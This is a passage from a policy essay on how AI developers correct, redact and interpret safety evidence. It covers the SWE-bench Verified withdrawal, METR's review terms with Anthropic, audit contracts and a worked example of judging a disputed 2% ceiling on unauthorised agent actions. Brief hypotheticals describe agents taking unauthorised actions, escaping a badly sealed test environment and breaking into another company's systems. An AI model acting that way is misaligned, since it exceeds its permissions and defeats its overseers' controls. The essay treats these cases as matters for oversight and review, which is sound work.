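Anthropic could have made the correction more useful. It appears deep in a 186-page report, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls it a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic strictly defines the difference between "low" and "very low", so readers can't tell how large the correction was. A good restatement gives the old and new results side by side, the cause of the error, the date someone found it and any decisions that relied on the old result. It also needs a notice at the top of the original document, which many people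 will find first.

### Withdrawing a broken benchmark

Sometimes a developer can't calculate a corrected result. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that experts selected from a larger benchmark. The ability to complete such tasks was a key part of the Medium level for autonomy in the company's safety framework at the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

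OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that the instructions had not requested.

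The other fault was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

These faults push scores in opposite directions. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, close to the record at the time of 80.9%. But a model that recalled 31 answers from memory could gain 6.2 percentage points. Nobody knows the size of both effects for every model, so OpenAI could not simply publish a corrected ranking. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems its model found difficult.

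OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so it had a stake in the decision. However, it published examples that others could check, including evidence against its own model. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and disclosed that it had found some memorised material there too, though less.

Old scores still have some value as a record of what developers claimed and why. Epoch AI keeps its *SWE-bench Verified* page online with the label "Flawed". It also states there that it uses 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, which readers need to know before comparing scores from different dates.

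### Rules on changes and corrections

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require developers to mark what changed or archive old versions. It also allows a developer to change its framework on the day it releases a model and explain the change a month later.

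This duty applies to the framework a company adopts to comply with the law, so it might not cover a change to Anthropic's voluntary policy, even when that policy contains the more detailed promise.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a changelog with every update to their framework, explaining how and why it changed, with a version number and date. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary, so the regulator can have a much better record of the changes than anyone else.

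Older rules from other industries deal with changes to the evidence itself. AS 1215, the US standard for documenting audits of public companies, sets a deadline for assembling the final file after the audit report is released. Amendments adopted in 2024 shortened it from 45 days to 14. After the deadline, the auditor may add documents but not remove any. Each addition must show its date, who prepared it and why it was added.

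The US drug regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of every entry, change and deletion, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. If a laboratory worker corrects a measurement from 50 to 5.0, an inspector must still be able to see the 50.

An AI developer could combine these rules without much difficulty by closing the evidence file for a model two weeks after publishing the system card, and accepting later additions only with a name, date and reason. The file would include the framework and metrics in force at the time. The developer could still make corrections, but reviewers would be able to distinguish an analysis added after an incident from the original assessment. They could not use AS 1215 or Part 11 to determine whether the original metric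 was any good, since both mainly protect records rather than the standards used to judge them.

### Catching unannounced edits

Outsiders can check whether developers announce their changes. The Midas Project's Watchtower tool monitors AI companies' published policies for edits. Such trackers save copies of web pages, compare each new copy with the last and show the differences to a person, who decides whether they matter.

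In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments from its website, which the Midas Project had noticed. Anthropic had made the commitments under the Biden administration in 2023, and they included pledges to share information about AI risks. The company replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. By July 2026 Anthropic had a page on how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments.

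The tracker had correctly found an edit, but the edit did not prove that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments. One dated sentence on the page could have prevented the uncertainty that the edit created. The opposite error is also possible, because a company can stop following a policy without changing its text, and comparing web pages will not reveal that.

Trackers can also miss a version that appears and disappears between two visits, and they can't see documents that a company shares only with regulators. Developers could close the first gap by putting a hash of every published version in a witnessed log. A tracker could then compare its copies with the log and ask the developer for any version it missed.

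## Deciding who interprets the record

Even if a developer dates every amendment and keeps every old version, a clause or log entry can still have two defensible meanings. Someone has to choose between them, and by default it is the developer, because it holds the evidence and few other people have seen enough of it to disagree.

### Six possible interpreters

The table compares the developer with five alternatives.

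| Interpreter | What it can see | Who can overrule it | Gain from a lenient reading | Gain from a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including what staff remember | Its board, or a regulator or court if a law applies | Earlier releases and no penalty | Public trust, and sometimes higher costs for rivals |
| Board or trust | What managers report, plus what it asks for | Courts, and in some companies shareholders | A more valuable company and easier relations with managers | Less blame after a disaster |
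| Paid auditor | What the contract allows | The client can replace it, and a regulator can reject its report | Repeat business | Reputation and protection from lawsuits |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer agrees to share | Nobody, unless the developer has a veto, but the developer can end its access | Continued access | Reputation and support from donors |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Courts and legislators | Fewer fights with a powerful industry | Credit for protecting the public |
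| Court | What the parties produce and experts explain | Higher courts, and legislators for future cases | Very little | Very little |

The people who know the evidence best usually have the most to gain from a particular reading of it. Courts have little stake in the outcome but work slowly. In the Tesla Autopilot case, the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a ruling that late could compensate victims but would not help anyone decide whether to release a model.

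Companies can benefit from strictness too. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against the original law. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. His own company might also gain customers from such a rule.

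An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it studies. The nonprofit METR needs developers to give it access to their models and free tokens for using them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic but received tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. A developer that disliked a review could refuse the next one. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's evidence several times.

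### How METR's terms with Anthropic changed

Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also had the company's answers to a checklist of assurances but could not publish them. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The terms changed considerably during 2026.

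| Review of Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The report, a private supplement and written answers | A veto over the whole review and a right to redact | Nothing |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the report | A veto over the whole review and a right to redact | Nothing |
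| November 2026, on research acceleration | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | A right to redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the May review, METR explained that Anthropic held a veto because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR wanted future terms to allow only redactions. From the start, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This made the veto much less useful for hiding criticism, because readers would have noticed if the review never appeared.

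Suppose an evaluator completes 100 reviews and finds serious problems in 30. If developers veto half of those 30, readers see 85 reviews, of which 15 (18%) are critical. If the evaluator can announce each review when it begins, readers know that 15 are missing and can ask why. An unused veto may still affect a review if the evaluator softens its criticism to avoid being vetoed. There is no sign that this happened in May, when METR wrote that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion.

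Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. After feedback from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had started to give another METR team much more access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa.

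Under the November terms, METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. At the top of its report, METR told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

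Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

So the evaluator gained independence while the public saw a smaller share of its evidence. METR had seen far more sensitive material than in May, which helps explain the smaller share. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a company that shows an evaluator little has little to redact.

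Terms can also differ between projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR was able to state that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore put more weight on the published evidence in that report than in the November one.

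### When evidence has several plausible meanings

Withholding a simple test score does little harm if a trusted evaluator can say whether it was above or below a limit. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. An evaluator's summary of such evidence already includes a choice between interpretations.

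Suppose an evaluator sees a confidential chart that may show whether AI is causing a company's research to speed up. On one interpretation, the chart is four times as likely if AI is the cause as if it is not. On another, it is equally likely either way. An evaluator who starts at even odds becomes 80% confident that AI is the cause under the first interpretation, but stays at 50% under the second. If the evaluator publishes only the word "probably", readers can guess which interpretation it accepted but can't judge whether that interpretation was sound.

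METR reported that improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores had sped up more than improvement across all developers taken together. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Because the scores are public, anyone can look for further evidence for either explanation, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do this with the redacted material.

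Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should be able to check an evaluator's scientific judgements themselves, and should have to trust only that it is not lying. Publishing the evidence also helps readers identify weak evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one. It also lets companies learn details of each other's safety work that they find legally and socially difficult to share in private.

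She also doubts that there is much to audit yet. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence. She accepts that full openness is impractical. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods, but METR did not publish the prompts or code.

Anthropic responds to this kind of argument by saying that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine that information privately and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This can work well where experts agree on how to read the evidence, but it works less well for research acceleration, on which METR's own team was not unanimous.

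Letting more trusted readers see the evidence would help even if it stayed secret from the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then ask their own experts to interpret it, although the public might still not see it.

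### Boards, trusts and staff

A board can overrule managers without disclosing trade secrets to outsiders, but it often relies on those managers to tell it when something needs attention. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews, have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz noted in his review of the August risk report that the trust had not requested an outside review. METR reviewed two sections of the report under its own agreements with the company.

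A power of this kind is more useful if it does not depend on someone noticing a problem. For example, a review could begin automatically whenever a developer's own estimate came within 20% of a threshold. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below a factor of two, would have triggered a review.

A developer can also circulate the unredacted version of a risk report to its staff. Engineers who ran a test may notice that the report describes it too favourably and can say so before publication. Wider circulation increases the risk of leaks, and employees who own shares have a financial interest in a favourable conclusion. Circulating the report also achieves little if staff who disagree can tell only the managers who wrote it.

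OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for insiders to know whom they may talk to. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company first said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

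The researchers dispute this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

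OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. Neither account shows that the three were contesting a particular compliance verdict. But an employee who wants to contest one will notice that contact with an outside evaluator preceded a dismissal, whatever the reason for it. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

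SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An employee who thinks a risk report misreads a test result may therefore have more protection when telling the Attorney General than when telling METR.

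### What public authorities can do

California does not routinely review developers' interpretations of their own records. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to commission an audit. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, while the Attorney General enforces the law. This division could produce conflicting interpretations. The office thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, but the Attorney General decides whether to sue.

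The November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The report also identifies how detailed safety frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces. The level of detail affects who interprets the frameworks, because a vague framework leaves most of the decisions to the developer.

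Few people have the expertise to do this work, and they often move between government and AI companies. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but reviewers should disclose recent employers and pending job offers, and should not review a company they are about to join.

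New York's counterpart to SB 53, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could publish its interpretation of an unclear clause before anyone has to sue. But it will need enough staff to investigate, since New York City officials missed most of the potential violations of the city's hiring law that state auditors found.

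The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce risks or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. These powers may not settle disputes about internal tests, because it is unclear how far the Act applies before a model's release.

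### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

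The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. A contract signed in December can require the new standards for later periods, but it should also state which definitions apply to evidence from before the standards existed. Otherwise a company and its auditor could judge those records by whichever definitions gave the better result.

Auditors and evaluators also do different jobs. An auditor compares a company's conduct with an agreed standard, whereas an evaluator may investigate a risk for which no standard exists. METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. If a company described an evaluator's limited review as an audit, readers would place too much confidence in the review.

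The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a way to show such differences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit with restricted access to continuous checks designed to detect deception by the company. Putting the level on the cover of each review would help readers judge how much the reviewer could have missed. METR's lightweight October review and its eleven-week assessment would probably receive different levels.

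### What an audit contract should settle

The contract should list the evidence the auditor will receive, such as raw test results, full transcripts, earlier versions of definitions and interviews with staff the auditor chooses. The evidence should also include the date each model became available to most employees. METR found these dates useful because a model can contribute to research inside a company long before its release, or without ever being released. If the developer refuses a request, the auditor should be able to publish the refusal.

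Staff need written permission to answer the auditor's questions and a clear list of what they may not share. If OpenAI and METR had such a list, it could help settle whether the three researchers broke a rule. The contract should also forbid retaliation against employees who answer honestly.

The auditor should have the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. The developer can have a fixed period, such as three weeks, to correct factual errors and propose redactions, and can then publish a reply alongside the auditor's report. The whole review should also have a deadline. METR's November review of the August risk report appeared 12 weeks after that report and assessed models from 15 July.

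For redactions, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) provides a useful model. Anthropic had redacted five passages from its public report, and METR gave the reason for each one and assessed it. A contract could require a log with an entry like this for every redaction:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | Section 4, third paragraph |
| Kind of information | Results of an internal test of training efficiency |
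| Reason | Could help competitors train models faster |
| Effect on the conclusions | The auditor would be much less confident without it |
| Others who have seen the original | The company's trust and a second auditor |
| Date for reconsidering the redaction | 1 June 2027 |

SB 53 already requires something similar when a developer redacts the documents it publishes under the law. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

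Some redactions deserve more deference than others. Instructions for evading a company's monitoring could remain dangerous for years, while a training method may lose its commercial value within months, so the developer can often publish it later. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is partly about safety, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks. But redactions made on those grounds also protect its competitive position, which is a good reason to let someone else decide whether they are necessary.

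Sometimes even describing the hidden evidence would reveal the secret, as METR found with some of the November redactions. The developer can then show the unredacted evidence to a second auditor, who states publicly whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. This exposes the secret to more people, so it makes sense mainly when the conclusion depends on the hidden evidence.

Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor is harder, because a developer that does both can favour lenient firms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, factories were randomly assigned auditors,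 who were paid from a central fund and had their readings checked at random.

The auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment achieved on its own. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI company. Still, AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign auditors from an approved list. Because so few firms are qualified, the regulator would have to check each one for conflicts of interest.

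The contract also needs a procedure for disputes. For disputes over redactions, the two sides can name an arbitrator with suitable security clearance who must decide within 14 days. If the arbitrator misses the deadline, the auditor can publish the report without the disputed passage and note the dispute in the log. This keeps the passage confidential for the time being without letting the developer delay the whole report.

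If the auditor and the developer disagree about what the evidence means, the auditor should publish both readings and the result under each. The contract can also specify what the developer must do until they resolve the disagreement. For an early-warning threshold, such as Anthropic's for research acceleration, the auditor's finding that a crossing is plausible could be enough to require closer monitoring. Requiring a halt to development on the same evidence would give a single auditor a great deal of power, so a regulator or court should be able to review that decision quickly.

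## Reviewing a disputed record step by step

Suppose the developer with 1,000 agent runs and a 2% ceiling finds that its rate is 2.4%, and then announces that it never meant test runs to count. An outside reviewer with full access to the records has to decide whether this is a correction or an evasion. The reviewer needs to ask both whether the new reading is right and whether the developer adopted it in good faith, because a developer can sincerely believe a wrong reading or choose a correct one for selfish reasons.

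### The procedure

A reviewer can work through seven steps:

1. Copy the log and every version of the definitions, including drafts, and record a hash of each file before interviewing anyone.
2. Build a timeline of when the developer published the rule, when the events took place, when anyone first knew the result and when the new reading first appeared.
3. Find out how people understood the words at the time, from earlier cases, internal messages and the code that did the counting.
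4. Calculate the verdict under every serious reading, including any that neither side has proposed.
5. Apply the new reading to past cases.
6. Work out who gains from each reading.
7. Report the finding, the reviewer's confidence in it and the evidence that would change it.

A reading is serious if a careful person could have reached it from the text before seeing the result. Dividing flagged runs by tool calls fails this test because the promise refers to runs.

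Goldacre and colleagues began much the same way when they checked medical trials for switched outcomes. For each trial, one researcher archived the published report, its appendices, the registry entry and the protocol in a shared folder. The researcher then looked for the latest list of outcomes dated before the trial started, using change logs or the registry's history if someone had edited the entry since. An AI reviewer can do the same with saved web pages and the version history of the metric's code.

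People may learn a result before its official date. If a dashboard showed a running count, an engineer may have known in April that the rate was too high, so the reviewer should also ask who had access to interim figures.

For the third step, old messages are better evidence than memories. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) reviews psychological research in which people misremembered their own predictions and believed they had foreseen what later happened. It also notes that people invent reasons for past choices and sincerely believe them. An engineer may honestly remember that test runs never counted, but if the same engineer counted one in a message from April, the message should carry more weight. Interviews are still useful for finding documents.

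### Signs of good and bad faith

| Question | Sign of good faith | Sign of bad faith | Why it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the developer announce the reading? | Before anyone knew the result | After a failing result | People often notice an ambiguity only when a result depends on it |
| Whom does the reading favour? | It makes the developer's result worse | It turns a fail into a pass | The correct reading will sometimes help the developer |
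| Does the developer apply it consistently? | To every comparable case, including past ones | Only to the disputed case | Earlier cases may have had different wording |
| Does the developer disclose the old reading? | It publishes both results together | It publishes only the new result | A developer can be open about a wrong reading |
| What evidence supports it? | Documents from before the events | Recollections, or an argument nobody made before | Small teams may write little down |

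The first sign, an exclusion announced after a failing result, does little to show whether the developer had always intended the exclusion or invented it afterward. In either case, the developer has a reason to mention it once they have failed.

Earlier documents are more useful. Suppose 60% of the sincere developers left a dated document showing their intention, and 5% of the others have a similar one because someone once suggested the idea. Finding such a document raises the probability that the developer was sincere from 50% to 92%, while finding none lowers it to 30%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a missing document should not settle the matter.

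Asking who benefits is most useful across many cases. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. This pattern suggests selective reporting, but it can't identify the trials at fault.

If a developer's last eight clarifications all helped it, a reviewer would have reason to be suspicious. The chance of all eight helping would be 0.4% if each had been equally likely to help or hurt. But developers look harder for ambiguities in rules they have failed, so even honest clarifications will tend to favour them. A reviewer can ask whether the developer has ever checked a passing result as carefully.

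A self-serving reading can still be correct because the developer's motive doesn't change what the rule meant when it was published. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should not defer to a federal agency's interpretation of its own rules if it is merely a "convenient litigating position" or a new interpretation that causes "unfair surprise". A court can still agree with the agency after examining the rule independently. A reviewer can treat a developer's late and favourable reading in the same way.

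### The 1,000 runs with dates

The developer published its promise on 1 March, and the last run ended on 31 May. Staff learned on 10 June that the rate was 2.4%. On 20 June the developer announced that test runs did not count and reported a rate of 1.75%, without mentioning the earlier figure.

The developer explained that agents in a sealed test environment can't harm anyone. Suppose the reviewer finds that only 120 of the 200 test runs took place in a sealed environment. The other 80, including 7 of the 10 flagged runs, had internet access. The developer's reason then supports excluding only the 120 sealed runs, which is a narrower exclusion than the one it announced.

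| Reading | Calculation | Rate | Verdict | Evidence for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run counts | 24 / 1,000 | 2.4% | Fail | The promise covers "agent runs" without exceptions |
| No test run counts | 14 / 800 | 1.75% | Pass | The announcement of 20 June |
| Only sealed test runs are excluded | 21 / 880 | 2.4% | Fail | The reason the developer gave |
| Blocked attempts do not count | 18 / 1,000 | 1.8% | Pass | "Unauthorised actions" could mean completed actions |

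The developer has not proposed the last reading, but the reviewer should still check it. If the developer's weekly reports had counted blocked attempts since March, the reviewer could give this reading little weight.

Next, the reviewer applies the exclusion to an earlier period. Suppose the developer had published a rate of 1.9% for the previous winter, based on 17 flagged runs out of 900. The 900 runs included 150 test runs, one of which was flagged. Without them, the rate would have been 16 out of 750, or 2.1%. In both periods, the developer's choice to count or exclude test runs gave it the lower rate. Its explanation would be more believable if it had corrected the winter figure to 2.1% in the same announcement.

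Late exclusions of this kind also occur in medicine. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* found 12 trials (13%) in which researchers excluded additional patients from the analysis without explaining why.

On this evidence, the reviewer could report:

> The developer probably broke its promise. The published wording has no exception for test runs, and the developer counted them in its winter figure. The review found no document from before 10 June that excludes them. The developer can exclude test runs in future periods if it amends the rule. A published definition from 1 March that already excluded them would reverse this finding.

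The reviewer can be almost certain of the arithmetic but less certain about the wording, and should say so. The evidence also doesn't establish that the developer acted dishonestly, because its staff may have used the winter figure without thinking about test runs.

### If a March document excludes test runs

Suppose the developer had published a definition of "agent runs" on 1 March that excluded all test runs. The correct rate would then be 1.75%, and the developer would have kept its promise. The June announcement would only have repeated an existing rule, and the winter figure would matter much less, because the developer was free to adopt a different definition in March. The reviewer should still report that 5% of the test runs were flagged, as a safety concern rather than a breach.

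A private document is harder to assess.

| Evidence from March | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| Definition published with the promise | The developer complied, at 1.75% |
| Internal memo with a reliable outside timestamp | The developer probably meant to exclude test runs, but had not told the public; the reviewer reports both results |
| Internal memo that could have been written later | Little change until the reviewer confirms the date |
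| Two memos with different definitions | Little support for either definition unless other records show which one staff used |

A genuine memo is much better evidence of the company's good faith than of what its public promise meant. It doesn't settle that meaning, because customers and regulators could read only the published words, and a company should not be able to narrow a promise with an exception it kept private.

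A dispute over an antidepressant trial shows how hard it can be to establish such facts later. In 2001 researchers reported that paroxetine was effective for depression in adolescents, although neither of the trial's two primary outcomes was statistically significant. They relied partly on additional measures that showed significant benefits. *Restoring Study 329* (2015), a reanalysis of the trial, left out those measures because its researchers "could not find any document" giving a scientific rationale for adding them.

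Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016), who ran the original trial, replied in *Re: Restoring Study 329* that they had added the measures before anyone knew which patients had received the drug. By then, specialists had come to doubt whether the original depression scale worked well for young patients. That would be a good reason to add them, and the 2001 paper had identified the primary outcomes and reported that they were not significant. But the reply came 19 years after the last patient enrolled. A dated note from the time could have shown when the researchers made the decision and why.

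The reviewer should also ask for every relevant document from March, not just the one the developer offers. When Goldacre and colleagues wrote to journals about switched outcomes, some researchers defended themselves by citing protocols that the public could not see. In one trial of blood pressure treatments, the registry listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched the June protocol. When several plans conflict, researchers can usually find one that fits the published result.

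### Hindsight bias in reviewers

Reviewers know how events turned out, which can make a risk seem more obvious than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this on 76 Stanford students, who heard evidence about whether a city should employ a drawbridge operator in winter to prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

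The researchers randomly assigned 25 students to act as planners before any flood, and the other 51 to act as jurors in a lawsuit after one. The jurors had to judge the risk from what the city knew before the flood. Both groups heard almost identical testimony. Only 6 of the 25 planners (24%) wanted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) thought the city should have hired the operator. The difference is 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 54).

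Warning jurors about hindsight didn't help. The judge told about half of them to beware of it and to think about how events could have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

The experiment has limitations. The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The students also received no instructions about the burden of proof, which may have increased the effect. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a later experiment in which 84 German judges showed the same bias.

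A related problem is that people judge the same conduct more harshly after a worse outcome. Experience in investigating accidents may reduce this effect. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people descriptions of hospital incidents and varied only the harm to the patient. Participants held staff more responsible when the patient died. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people with expertise in patient safety.

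In the 1,000-run case, hindsight could make a reviewer too harsh. If a test agent later broke into another company's systems, it would seem obvious that the promise should have covered test runs. But the reviewer has to decide what the promise meant in March, before anyone knew about the break-in.

Working through another possible outcome can help reviewers. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen showed some participants both a harmless and a harmful ending to a story about flood precautions, then told them which had happened. The outcome's effect on judgements of negligence fell from 0.60 to 0.12 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped much less. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best.

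A review team can adapt these methods. One member can interpret the March wording before seeing the counts or learning about any later incident. Another can suppose the results were reversed, so that excluding test runs turned a pass into a fail, and ask whether the developer and its critics would still defend the same readings. The team can't keep a reviewer unaware of the outcome when the incident is famous, as the attack on Hugging Face was.

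Reviewers should still give outcomes some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts haven't systematically considered how an outcome can be evidence about the original risk or the quality of a decision. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a test environment was badly sealed. An agent would escape from a badly sealed environment with probability 20%, and from a well-sealed one with probability 1%. After an escape, the chance that the environment was badly sealed rises to 69%. The reviewer can reasonably infer that the seal was probably bad, but not that the developer knew about the weakness or that its promise covered test runs.

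### Practising with proof drills

An organisation can find out before a dispute whether its records would support a review. In March 2026, The Regulatory Review proposed the *proof drill*, a regular exercise in which staff from several departments reconstruct one recent decision that AI influenced. They must produce a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The suggested starting deadline for some kinds of work is 72 hours, but riskier decisions may need a different one.

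The file has four parts. The first is a timestamped account of the input, the output, the resulting action and any human edits. The second identifies the model, instructions and settings in use, along with approvals for important changes. The third lists the information that shaped the decision and its sources. The fourth names the person responsible for reviewing the case and records their checks, the monitoring results for the period and the reasons for any later changes.

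A drill can reveal that a log is missing, that nobody knows which model was running, or that the only person who can explain an approval has left. The Regulatory Review says that a failed drill is "not proof of wrongdoing" and recommends fixing the gap and repeating the drill.

Reconstructing one decision is weak evidence that staff could reconstruct the others. If staff could not reconstruct 5% of an organisation's decisions, a drill on one randomly chosen case would have a 5% chance of exposing the problem, and 12 monthly drills would have a 46% chance. The drills would be even less informative if managers picked cases they knew were well documented. A complete file can also contain false entries, and it doesn't show whether the organisation interprets its rules consistently.

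Drills would be more useful for disputes about interpretation if the file also included the metric's definition and the case's classification. If the developer had held such a drill on a test run in April, its staff would have had to decide whether that run counted towards the 2% ceiling. The reviewer would then have had a dated example of how the developer understood its promise two months before the result was known.
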